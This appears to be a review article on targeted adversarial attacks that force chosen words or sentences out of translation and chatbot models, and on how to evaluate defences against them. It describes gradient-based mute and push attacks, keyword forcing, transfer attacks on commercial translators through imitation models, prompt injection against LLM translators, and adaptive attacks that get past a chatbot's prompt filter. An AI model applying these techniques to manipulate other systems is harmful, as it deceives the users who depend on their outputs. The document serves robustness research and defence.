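# Adversarial training and robust decoding as defences against attacker-chosen outputs in translation and dialogue models

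## Translation and dialogue models, and what an attacker can ask of them

Adversarial training and robust decoding are two ways of protecting neural text generators from manipulated input. In adversarial training, developers add deliberately altered inputs to the training data and pair them with the correct output. Robust decoding changes only the procedure that turns the model's word probabilities into text. Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers worked on both, along with methods that clean the input before the model processes it, for the networks then used in machine translation and chatbots.

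An attacker who can alter the input to a translation or dialogue model may want only to spoil the output, or may want the model to produce a particular word or sentence. The second aim is more dangerous. In 2017, Facebook's translation system rendered an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them", and the error led to a wrongful arrest. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, recount the case and note that the system had confused two words one character apart. That error was accidental, but an attacker might be able to cause a similar one deliberately.

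### How an encoder-decoder model learns

A sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder, which turns the input text into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its content), and a decoder, which writes the output one word at a time. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) uses LSTMs for both parts to translate English into French. LSTMs are recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word and carry a memory forward. In this design, the decoder receives the input only as a single vector of fixed size. Later models added attention, which lets the decoder weigh the input words afresh at each step, and the Transformer consists mostly of attention layers.

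At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the input $x$ and the words written so far. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1,\dots,y_m)$ is the product of these:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the last "word" is an end-of-sentence marker, so outputs can have any length. The training data consist of pairs: a sentence and its human translation, or a line of dialogue and the reply that followed. The training loss, as He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, write it, is the negative log-probability of the correct output:

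$$L(\theta;x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

A correct word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Gradient descent shifts the parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs.

This loss depends only on the correct output and has no term that penalises an insult or a particular mistranslation. Training lowers the probability of such outputs only because the probabilities at each step must sum to one, and only for inputs in the data. For an input unlike any of these, the loss gives no direct reason to expect a sensible answer. He and Glass regard the high probability their dialogue models gave to malicious sentences as an undesirable consequence of this standard training.

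### Decoding rules

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into text. Trying every possible output is infeasible. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the size of the search space as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length, so the 80,000-word output vocabulary of Sutskever and colleagues allows about $10^{49}$ ten-word sequences.

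Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and never goes back. Beam search keeps a small number $B$ of partial outputs. At each step it extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary, then keeps only the $B$ most probable results. An output that reaches the end marker leaves the beam and is saved as a finished candidate. Beam search with $B=1$ is greedy decoding. On English-to-French translation, scored on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, an ensemble of five LSTMs got 33.00 with a beam of 1, 34.50 with a beam of 2 and 34.81 with a beam of 12, so most of the gain came from increasing the beam from 1 to 2.

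Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that beam search on open-ended text produces bland, repetitive prose, while sampling from the full distribution drifts into incoherence because thousands of unlikely words together hold a large share of the probability. The usual remedies reduce the chance of drawing these words. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable words. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the set shrinks when a few words hold most of the probability. A temperature below 1 keeps every word available but shifts probability toward the likely ones. Translation normally uses beam search because the input determines most of the output. Dialogue leaves more freedom, and He and Glass give diversity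 as the reason for sampling there.

Under greedy decoding, an attacker must make the chosen word the most probable one at its step, and the model then outputs it every time. Under sampling, the word needs only enough probability to have a reasonable chance of being drawn, so the attack won't work every time.

Success under sampling depends on the chosen probability threshold. He and Glass recorded a "hit" when the average or minimum probability of the target sentence's words exceeded the probability the model gives an average word of real test dialogue. On technical-support conversations, their attention model gave an average word a probability of about 1 in 51. A five-word insult whose words all sit exactly at that threshold has a probability of roughly 1 in 350 million per draw. Hits may be well above the threshold, and a typical human reply is no more likely word for word, but a hit of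 this kind is much weaker than a sentence the attacker can produce at will. Truncated sampling is a further complication because it never draws a word outside the nucleus.

### Spoiling the output, or choosing it

An untargeted attack aims only to make the output worse. The attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that raises the loss on the correct output $y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead looks for an $x'$ that lowers the loss on a chosen text $t$. This text may be a word, as when Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to replace "therapist" with "psychopath" in a translation. They also define a milder attack that only removes a word, such as "not", from the translation.

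In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) require the output to contain every keyword on a list set by the attacker. In their example, changing one verb in a sentence about a policeman helping protesters makes the German translation mean that he arrested them. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, also aim to make a predefined keyword appear in the translation while keeping the input sentence close to the original.

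Untargeted damage is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, because undefended translation models break so easily. When Ebrahimi and colleagues inserted one character into every word of French sentences, random insertions lowered translation quality almost as much (to 4.85 on a 100-point scale) as insertions chosen with full knowledge of the model (4.74). The informed attacker did clearly better when the goal was to remove or insert a particular word in the translation. They concluded that researchers should judge attacks by specific goals instead.

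Most of these attacks start from a real sentence and limit how much the attacker may edit it. Image attacks usually limit how much any pixel may change. Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, so researchers cap the number of edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the characters in their goal-directed attacks, and *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) allowed three word substitutions. A cap alone does not protect the meaning, because one substitution can turn "friendly" into its opposite, and a model that translates the changed sentence correctly has made no error. Michel and colleagues therefore ask that an edit preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the translation.

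The same mistake inflates the results of targeted attacks. If the attacker wants the Chinese word for "sleeping" in the output and the edit puts "sleeping" into the English input, the model has translated correctly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, checked for this with a bilingual dictionary and judged 44% of Seq2Sick's adversarial examples invalid.

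In free search, the attacker may submit any input, including ungrammatical strings, to find one that makes the model favour a chosen output. He and Glass call this a trigger input. There is no original sentence, so there is no edit budget and no correct output to compare with. The harm is in the reply itself, since a help-desk agent should not insult anyone, whatever they type. He and Glass also ran a stricter version in which the trigger input must be about as probable under a language model as ordinary dialogue, to approximate what real users might write. A defence against small edits may give no protection against free search, which may find inputs far from any real sentence.

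Attackers sometimes plant altered examples in the training data, which Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) call poisoning in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. They can then use the planted trigger on the trained model without having to search for an input that works.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to each possible edit. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. An attacker without access to the parameters can use a transfer attack, building the input on a substitute model and then using it on the real one, as Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) did against unknown translation models in *TransFool*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) documents earlier work that used the same label for different settings, so evaluators have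 to specify whether the attacker gets probabilities, finished text or a limited number of queries.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. This assumption leads to the adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs or reruns with the defence in mind. Adaptive attacks are needed because a defence can make gradients useless to an existing attack without removing any harmful inputs. An attacker can then find those inputs again by changing the loss function or working through a substitute model.

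Random testing cannot replace testing against a deliberate attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion inputs, whereas an attacker searches for that input. Developers' own attacks can also miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

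### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Write $S(x)$ for the set of inputs that the edit budget allows around $x$. Adversarial training then aims at

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta;x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack, which finds the allowed edit that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the correct output $y$ on that edited input. Training alternates between the two steps.

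For text the inner step is a search over combinations of edits, too slow to solve exactly at every update. Ebrahimi and colleagues use gradients to pick the best edit for each word independently, in one pass, which makes training about three times slower than usual. Michel and colleagues pick three substitutions at once, for less than double the time, and mix clean and attacked examples:

$$L'(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta;x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta;x',y)$$

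With $\alpha=1$, the model trains only on altered input. The method assumes $y$ is still the right answer for $x'$. When an edit changes the meaning, the model learns a wrong translation.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a translation model resists targeted attacks. If a model gave the correct output a probability of at least 0.99 on every allowed input, all other outputs, including the attacker's target, could together have at most 0.01. A classifier with a few labels can come near that, but a translation model cannot, because it spreads its probability over many acceptable wordings. A lower loss on one reference translation therefore only loosely limits the probability of any particular wrong word. The inner search is also approximate, so it misses some allowed inputs. The objective does not directly cover free search, because a nonsense input has no correct output $y$.

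### BLEU and self-BLEU

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, let $p_n$ be the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference, counting each one at most as often as the reference contains it. With output length $c$ and reference length $r$,

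$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\!\big(1,\,e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\cdot\exp\!\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

The middle factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. BLEU matches exact words, so a good synonym counts as an error. BLEU tracked judgements of meaning less closely than chrF, which compares runs of characters, in the human ratings that Michel and colleagues collected.

Self-BLEU replaces the human reference with the model's own output on the clean input. If $f(x)$ is the model's output,

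$$\text{self-BLEU}(x,x')=\mathrm{BLEU}\big(f(x'),\,f(x)\big)$$

A high value means that the edit barely changed the output. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, use a symmetric form, the harmonic mean of the score taken in both directions, and call it consistency. *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) adopts their measure to test a defence. (Zhu and colleagues gave the name Self-BLEU in 2018 to a statistic on generated text, which Holtzman and colleagues use in comparing decoding rules. It is not the same quantity.)

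Niu and colleagues warn that a model can change its wording and still translate well, so low consistency does not prove failure. A misleadingly high score is the greater danger when an attacker is trying to control the output, since one swapped verb can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its n-grams in place.

### What a test has to report

Attacker control is the share of chosen outputs that an attacker can obtain. To say that a defence removed some of it, a test must state:

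- which outputs the attacker aimed at, how the testers chose them, and how they ruled out edits that simply put the target's meaning into the source;
- the edit budget, or the fact that any input was allowed;
- the attacker's access to the model, and whether the attacker knew of the defence;
- the decoding rule, both during the attack and when counting successes;
- the success rate on the undefended and the defended model, with the same targets and budget.

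The decoding rule is easy to get wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed attack gradients with greedy decoding but scored their defended models with a beam of 4. This was a reasonable way to save computation, but it meant the attacker optimised against a slightly different system from the one that was scored. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting performance on clean input and a curve of attack success against budget, and they caution that no checklist guarantees a sound evaluation.

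Suppose an attack makes an undefended model output 60 of 100 words chosen by the attacker. Testers replay the same 60 inputs on the defended model and 5 still work, so the defence seems to have removed 92% of the attacker's control. When they rerun the search against the defended model, they obtain 15 words, and the figure falls to 75%. If the first search found nearly all the words obtainable from the undefended model, 75% is an upper limit on what the defence achieved against this kind of attacker, because a better search of the defended model might find more than 15.

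## How much control attackers had over undefended models

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers measured how much control attackers had over the outputs of undefended models, mostly in translation. Their success rates range from below 1% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from what each team counted as a success.

### Muting a word or pushing one in

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that read German, Czech or French character by character and write English words. Their mute attack removes a chosen word from the translation, and their push attack also puts another chosen word in its place. Both reuse the training loss on a single word. If $t$ is the word to remove, $t'$ its replacement and $J$ the negative log-probability of one output word, the attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

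$$\text{mute: }\max_{x'} J(x',t)\qquad\qquad \text{push: }\min_{x'} J(x',t')$$

Neither formula mentions the rest of the translation, so nothing in the search itself protects it.

The attacker may replace, insert, delete or swap characters. Testing every possible edit would take thousands of model runs, so the attacker estimates each edit's effect from gradients. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes the loss by roughly the derivative with respect to $b$ minus the derivative with respect to $a$, and a single forward and backward pass gives all these derivatives. The estimate is rough (its rank correlation with the true change was 0.61) but good enough to rank candidates. The attacker makes the best edit, recomputes the gradients and repeats, up to a budget of 20% of the characters. For push attacks, which are harder, the search keeps the five best partly edited sentences at each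 step. Ebrahimi and colleagues also barred edits that produced another word in the model's vocabulary, because these can change the correct translation. For example, if "nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked), "nude" is a correct translation.

Successful mute attacks used very little of the budget, changing 1.9 characters on average in French and German and 1.5 in Czech, while an attacker making random edits needed between 5.3 and 7.7. These averages include mutes that wrecked the rest of the sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a stricter test for success rates. An attack counted only if the BLEU score of the attacked translation, measured against the original translation, reached a set fraction of the score for a perfect attack, which would change only the chosen word.

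Push attacks were much harder. The English vocabularies held between 49,000 and 69,000 words, and Ebrahimi and colleagues expected most of them to be unreachable, so they started with the word the model already ranked second. The success rate for the 100th-ranked word was more than ten times lower. In one 100th-ranked example, the attack changed "competition" to "throwaway", but it had to rewrite the German "Wettbewerb" as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". On this evidence, an attacker could often force the model's second choice but only rarely an arbitrary word.

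### Forcing keywords into the output

Cheng and colleagues relaxed the goal. In Seq2Sick the keywords may appear anywhere in the output, and the rest of the translation may change. Let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the score the model gives word $y$ at position $t$, before it converts scores into probabilities. For a set of keywords $K$ the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{k\in K}\;\min_{t}\;\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;\max_{y\neq k} z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

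The difference inside the formula is the gap between the keyword's score and the highest score of any other word. The minimum over $t$ picks the position where that gap is smallest, and $\epsilon$ sets the margin by which the keyword must outscore the other words. A mask prevents two keywords from being assigned to the same position. The attack replaces whole words, and a penalty on the number of replaced words keeps most of the sentence unchanged.

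Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on an English-to-German LSTM with 500 short sentences, drawing the keywords at random from German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It forced one keyword into the translation every time, changing 1.8 words on average. Two keywords worked in 91.0% of cases and took 4.0 changes, while three worked in 69.6% and took 5.3. The sentences averaged only 11.5 words, so forcing three keywords meant changing nearly half of the input. Success with one keyword was 17% lower on a Transformer that splits words into pieces. Cheng and colleagues did not claim control over whole sentences, and thought that such models could not be made to produce some sentences.

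By 2023 keyword attacks also worked well on Transformers. Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked publicly available English-to-French and English-to-German models on 1,000 news sentences each, with full access to the parameters. They got the French word for "war" into 99.3% of translations and the German word into 83.8%. On the same models, Seq2Sick's success rates were 86.7% and 27.4%. Like Seq2Sick, their attack chooses the easiest position for the keyword again at every step, and it succeeded much less often when they fixed the position. The search took about eight seconds per sentence on one data-centre GPU.

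Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that success in French rose from 76.1% for the second-ranked word to 85.5% for the 100th-ranked. This seems to contradict Ebrahimi and colleagues, but here the attacker could pick the position and only had to make the keyword appear. When an attempt failed, the attacker also tried again with a weaker penalty on changing the sentence. Similarity to the original fell from 0.91 to 0.84 between the two ranks, so some of the extra success probably came from larger edits.

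A second-ranked word may also be harmless. In one example the target is "programme", and the attack turns "plan de sauvetage" into "programme de sauvetage". Both are reasonable French translations of "rescue package".

### Successes that were correct translations

In some of Seq2Sick's published examples, the attack added a translation or synonym of a target word to the input. To get "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into a German translation, it changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes". To get "police arrest" into a news summary, it inserted "cops cops". Cheng and colleagues checked whether their edits preserved meaning by running a sentiment classifier on 500 summarisation inputs, and the label changed for only 2.2%. This is weak evidence, because adding a dog or the police to a sentence can change its meaning without changing its sentiment.

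Wu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers had "largely overestimated" the success of targeted attacks on translation. Against an English-to-Chinese Transformer, Seq2Sick got its keyword into the output in 59.2% of cases. The dictionary check rejected 44% of these, leaving a success rate of about 33%.

The correction lowered success rates more for attacks that remove a word. Before the check, replacing 30% of the input at random succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% for a gradient attack called Targeted Flips. Random replacement often deletes the source word whose translation is supposed to disappear. The check rejected 64% of the random successes and 68% of the gradient ones, leaving success rates of roughly 19% and 15%. The gradient attack therefore did no better than random replacement, although it edited far less of each sentence. Random replacement never inserted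 a chosen keyword, so insertion is better evidence that an attacker controls the model's output.

Wu and colleagues then proposed stricter rules for removal. The attacker may not change the source word, every dictionary translation of it must disappear from the output, and the altered sentence must still be fluent and meaningful. Their white-box attack uses gradients to learn which replacement words work and two language models to penalise unnatural sentences. It succeeded in 82.8% of cases against an LSTM and 72.9% against a Transformer, changing about 12% of the input. On a larger set of nearly 54,000 examples from web text, its success rate against the Transformer was 57.9%. People rated 100 of the altered sentences and found 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless, so some of these successes might be disputed too.

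Muting therefore still has a high success rate once the criticism is taken into account. The evidence for insertion is less certain, because Wu and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 attack, which counted any output containing the keyword as a success. Some of the 99% for "war" may come from edits that introduced war into the English sentence.

### Attacking a commercial service through a copy

The attacks described so far need the model's parameters, which companies do not publish. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, avoided this problem by training copies. They had Google, Bing and Systran translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German, then trained a Transformer on each system's translations. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. Each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of the original on news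 text. The copies' wording was also close to the originals'. BLEU between their outputs was 66 to 69, compared with 62 for two models trained on the same data from different random starting points.

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients on it and send the resulting inputs to the real service. Wallace and colleagues tested two such attacks on 200 news sentences. Targeted flips, which Wu and colleagues later re-examined, tries to replace a word in the translation with its antonym. Malicious nonsense starts from a sentence that already has the desired translation, such as a threat, and garbles the input as much as possible without changing the output. In one case Google translated a nearly unreadable string as the German for "I will bomb the country".

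| Service | Flips: success on copy | Flips: share that transferred | Flips: both steps | Nonsense: success on copy | Nonsense: share that transferred | Nonsense: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

The "both steps" columns multiply the two rates before them to show how often the attacker got the chosen output from the real service, which was between 10% and 19% of the time. An attacker who can check candidates on the public website and discard the failures would do better over several tries. Building the attacks on a copy of the service's model helped, since attacks built on an ordinary model trained on public data transferred to Google only 8.8% of the time.

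Wu and colleagues' 68% does not apply directly to this table. They counted a flip whenever the original word disappeared, whereas Wallace and colleagues required the antonym to appear and barred the attack from inserting that antonym or its synonyms into the source. That rule did not stop the attack from altering the source word itself, so some of these flips may still be fair translations of a changed sentence.

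Wallace and colleagues also found phrases that work on almost any sentence. Adding "Siehe" (German for "see") seven times made Systran's output nearly unrelated to its original translation. The BLEU score between the two was 5.5, compared with about 60 after adding seven random word pieces instead. A different phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test inputs. An attacker could use this to exercise some control over what a translation omits, even in sentences the attacker did not write. These attacks worked in April 2020. Wallace and colleagues notified the companies and proposed a defence that changes which translation the service returns.

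### Choosing a chatbot's reply

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a public LSTM chatbot trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They used only its replies, without gradients or a copy of the model. They trained a second network, the reverse dialogue generator, to take a desired reply and write a message meant to provoke it. They first fed the chatbot 160,000 tweets and trained the generator to predict each tweet from the chatbot's reply. Then they improved the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding messages whose replies came close to the desired one. For each new target reply, the generator proposes 50 or 200 messages, and the attacker tries them all and keeps the best.

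Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chatbot's reply was similar enough to the target, even if the wording differed. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence and measured the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, the generator succeeded for about 80% to 100% of targets. That threshold is low, because when they sent the chatbot the original messages that the human-written targets had answered, its replies already averaged 0.52 against targets of four to six words and 0.57 against those of seven to ten. The generator raised these averages to 0.69 and 0.73, which is a real improvement, but an average of word vectors ignores word order and can miss a negation. For example, "I'm not. I'm just trying to be a better person" scored 0.95 against "I'm just trying to be a good person".

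The targets were also easy because half of them were replies the chatbot had already given to other messages, so at least one input was certain to produce each of these. The generator did markedly better on these replies than on sentences written by people, which are often more specific than what such a chatbot tends to produce. The target lists came from ordinary Twitter traffic and did not single out insults or threats. He and Glass did target malicious replies, with white-box access, and their hit rates are the better baseline for a defence against such replies.

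The reverse generator's messages read like normal conversation, so a filter that blocks gibberish would let them through. For example, it produces "how is nephew?" to get the reply "he's a good guy".

### Instructions written into the text

Many translation systems now run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from general text and follow written instructions. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (2026), a dedicated translation model receives its source and target languages as fixed tags, while an LLM receives a request in ordinary language in the same prompt as the text to translate. Whoever writes that text can therefore add their own request, which is called prompt injection.

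Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*. They took 817 factual questions and put a sentence before each telling the model to answer it instead of translating it. Since every correct translation ends in a question mark, they counted the outputs that did. With this sentence added, the share averaged over their models fell from 73% to 49% for English into German, and from 90% to 63% for German into English. Some larger GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones, though adding a single example translation to the prompt prevented this pattern in Llama 2. The measure is crude, because a model passes if it copies the question without translating it and fails if it outputs blanks.

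A few months later Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, similarly tested the systems entered in that year's WMT translation competition, with another LLM judging the outputs. When directly instructed to answer a question instead of translating it, general-purpose LLMs answered in 46% of cases, compared with 6% on clean questions. LLMs fine-tuned for translation answered in 26% of cases, and anonymised commercial online services in 14%. The online services' rate rose to 32% when the attack inserted a finished translation before the new instruction, as though the original job were done. The judge may have counted too many outputs as answers, since a mixed group that included conventional encoder-decoder systems, which have no training in following instructions, also scored 22% on the direct attack.

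In late 2025 Google moved its translation service to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. Users soon found that if they entered a question in Chinese and added an English line asking for the answer in parentheses, the service sometimes returned both the translation and an answer. A LessWrong post, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), reproduced this on 7 February 2026, though one commenter could reproduce it only with automatic language detection on. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) traced the behaviour to the app's Advanced mode and found that switching to Classic mode avoided it. These reports describe individual cases and give no success rates.

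Mute and push attacks depend on the model misinterpreting a distorted input, but an injected instruction works because the model interprets it correctly and then follows it. The attacker needs no gradients, copy of the model or search, and one sentence can work on many systems. An edit budget does little to constrain an attacker who wrote the text or can add a line to it. The correct output is still a translation of the instruction, so testers can tell failure from success more easily than in free search.

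The 2024 rates, however, measure only how often a model answered instead of translating. The model still chose the wording of its answer, so these rates are not comparable with the keyword rates for Seq2Sick. A test in which the injected line dictates a particular sentence would be closer to the attacker control measured in the older work.

Researchers who use LLMs as translators now guard against the problem in their experiments. The translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes an instruction to treat the source only as text to translate and not to follow any commands in it. The model receives this instruction the same way it would receive an attacker's, as a sentence in its input.

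## What resistance to input errors implies about attacker-chosen outputs

An attacker whose permitted edits never change a model's output cannot choose that output. Let $f(x)$ be the output under a deterministic decoding rule, such as greedy choice or beam search, and let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs within the edit budget. If

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in S(x),$$

then every edit yields $f(x)$, and a target that $f(x)$ does not already contain is out of reach. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for text classifiers, states the usual form of such a guarantee: a certified radius of $d$ means that no change of up to $d$ words alters the label. Under sampling the output varies even for a fixed input, so a guarantee has to limit the target's probability instead.

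Requiring that an attack never change the output is sufficient to prevent attacker-chosen outputs, but much stronger than necessary. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, call this condition stability and distinguish it from validity, which requires only that no attack can produce an output from a defined harmful set. In their example, cleaning advice that opens with "To" instead of "You" has changed harmlessly, while advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous. The two properties are largely the same for a classifier with few labels, but they can differ for a text generator. A model may reword its answer after every typo yet never give the dangerous advice, while another may change only one word in one sentence, but to the word the attacker chose.

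### Average scores and failed attacks

Nobody can verify the condition by trying every edit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $3\times10^{16}$ ways to replace three words in a 12-word sentence. Testers therefore run one attack or add random noise, and report an average.

A failed attack gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case robustness, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They used 50 harmful requests to attack a Llama chatbot protected by a filter against improbable-looking prompts. When they optimised the attack against the chatbot alone, it succeeded 8.0% of the time on the protected system, which would suggest that the system was 92% robust. When they optimised it against the chatbot and filter together, it succeeded 88.0% of the time with the same number of search steps, and 99.3% with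 five times as many.

Resistance to random noise is even weaker evidence of resistance to attacker-chosen outputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a French-to-English model trained on three kinds of spelling noise. It scored 34.0 BLEU on randomly corrupted text, almost the same as on clean text. When they used gradients to choose one further edit per word, it scored 7.1, compared with 5.4 for a model without any such training. That attack aimed only to lower quality, so the 7.1 doesn't measure how often an attacker could obtain a particular word.

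Averages also hide targeted changes because of how BLEU counts. Take a 12-word translation with no repeated words and replace one word between positions 4 and 9. The sentence has 12 single words, 11 pairs, 10 triples and 9 four-word sequences, and the replaced word belongs to one, two, three and four of these respectively. The length is unchanged, so

$$\text{self-BLEU}=100\cdot\Big(\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{9}{11}\cdot\tfrac{7}{10}\cdot\tfrac{5}{9}\Big)^{1/4}\approx 73.$$

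The score is the same whether the new word is a synonym or reverses the meaning. In the policeman example from Cheng and colleagues, replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) in the nine-word German sentence gives about 75. Replacing the words at positions 4 and 8 of the 12-word sentence with synonyms gives only 39. If an attacker reverses the meaning of one translation in ten and leaves the others untouched, the average over the test set is still about 97.

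A push attack is meant to leave the rest of the translation intact, so a high self-BLEU is part of the goal. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, "feminist" became "ruin" and nothing else changed, which is the best score a push attack can get. A defender who looked only at self-BLEU would have mistaken this for a mild disturbance. Human judgement would catch it, but BLEU is a poor substitute. On the English sentence pairs that Michel and colleagues had people rate for meaning, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.357, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

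Spoiling the whole output can be harder than forcing a single word. Cheng and colleagues also ran an attack that tries to change the word at every position of the translation. It succeeded for 89.4% of sentences and changed 3.5 input words on average, so it failed more often than forcing one random keyword and needed about twice as many changes. A defence might stop an attacker who can change only a few input words from spoiling the whole output, but still let them force a single keyword.

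### Nonsense inputs and untested targets

Even a perfect guarantee around real sentences would leave most inputs uncovered. There are about $2\times10^{56}$ possible 12-word strings over a 50,000-word vocabulary, and a guarantee against three substitutions around each of a million real sentences would cover at most about one in $10^{34}$ of them. Nearly all the rest are nonsense, but an attacker using free search can submit them. Adversarial training might help on these inputs, since the same parameters process every input, but it gives no guarantee.

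Stability can even help the attacker. Suppose a nonsense string already makes a help-desk model produce an insult. If the model is stable around that string, small edits to it produce the same insult, so the attack works even with typos.

Resistance to one list of targets is similarly limited, because validity is defined separately for each target. Ghitu and Wicker's method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote on the next word. A single poisoned training example can affect only one part, so at worst it flips one vote. In an invented example, 100 such models vote on what to mix with bleach, with 60 for "water", 30 for "vinegar", 10 for "soap" and none for "ammonia". Flipping 16 votes is enough to make "vinegar" win, while "soap" takes 26 and "ammonia" 31. A guarantee that 30 poisoned examples cannot produce "ammonia" therefore doesn't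 rule out "vinegar", which needs only 16.

Poisoned data and edited inputs are different attacks, but the same reasoning applies to both. If a test fails to make the model output "war", that is evidence about the model's resistance to producing "war" and perhaps words it treats similarly.

Drawing targets at random does not solve this either. Ebrahimi and colleagues' German-to-English model had an output vocabulary of 66,000 words. If fifty of those would do serious harm in a given setting, a random list of 500 targets would contain none of them about two times in three. The average success rate on such a list may be accurate for the whole vocabulary but a poor estimate for the words an attacker would pick.

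### Whether a large output space protects

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. An image classifier might have 1,000 labels, while a translation model has an almost unlimited number if every possible output sentence counts as a label. A targeted attack must find an input that leads to one of them. They added that words are discrete, so a person can notice a changed word more easily than a changed pixel.

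A nearly empty target region is plausible when the attacker wants one exact sentence, although Seq2Sick did not try to force one. Most attackers can accept many different sentences. Roughly one in 4,200 of all 12-word strings over a 50,000-word vocabulary contains a given word, and the share rises with length. A keyword is therefore only about four times as rare a target as one label in 1,000. Seq2Sick's perfect success rate with a single keyword fits this estimate better than it fits a nearly empty target region.

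Counting also treats all outputs as equally likely, but a trained model puts most of its probability on a few. The attacker has to close the gap between the target's score and the best score, and that gap may be small for a close alternative. This fits Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that the success of push attacks fell steeply for lower-ranked words, though the later attack that allowed the keyword anywhere in the output showed no such fall. The size of the vocabulary matters less than how close in score the harmful alternatives are for a given sentence, which has to be measured.

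A large output space makes untargeted attacks easier, because the output can change in more ways. Cheng and colleagues left out ordinary untargeted attacks because a one-word difference was trivial to achieve. Their point about noticing edits is weaker in translation, since the person relying on a translation often cannot read the source.

### Certified guarantees for generated text

A certificate is a proof that holds against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. Several methods now provide certificates for language models, but none of those described below covers a translation model whose source sentence an attacker edits.

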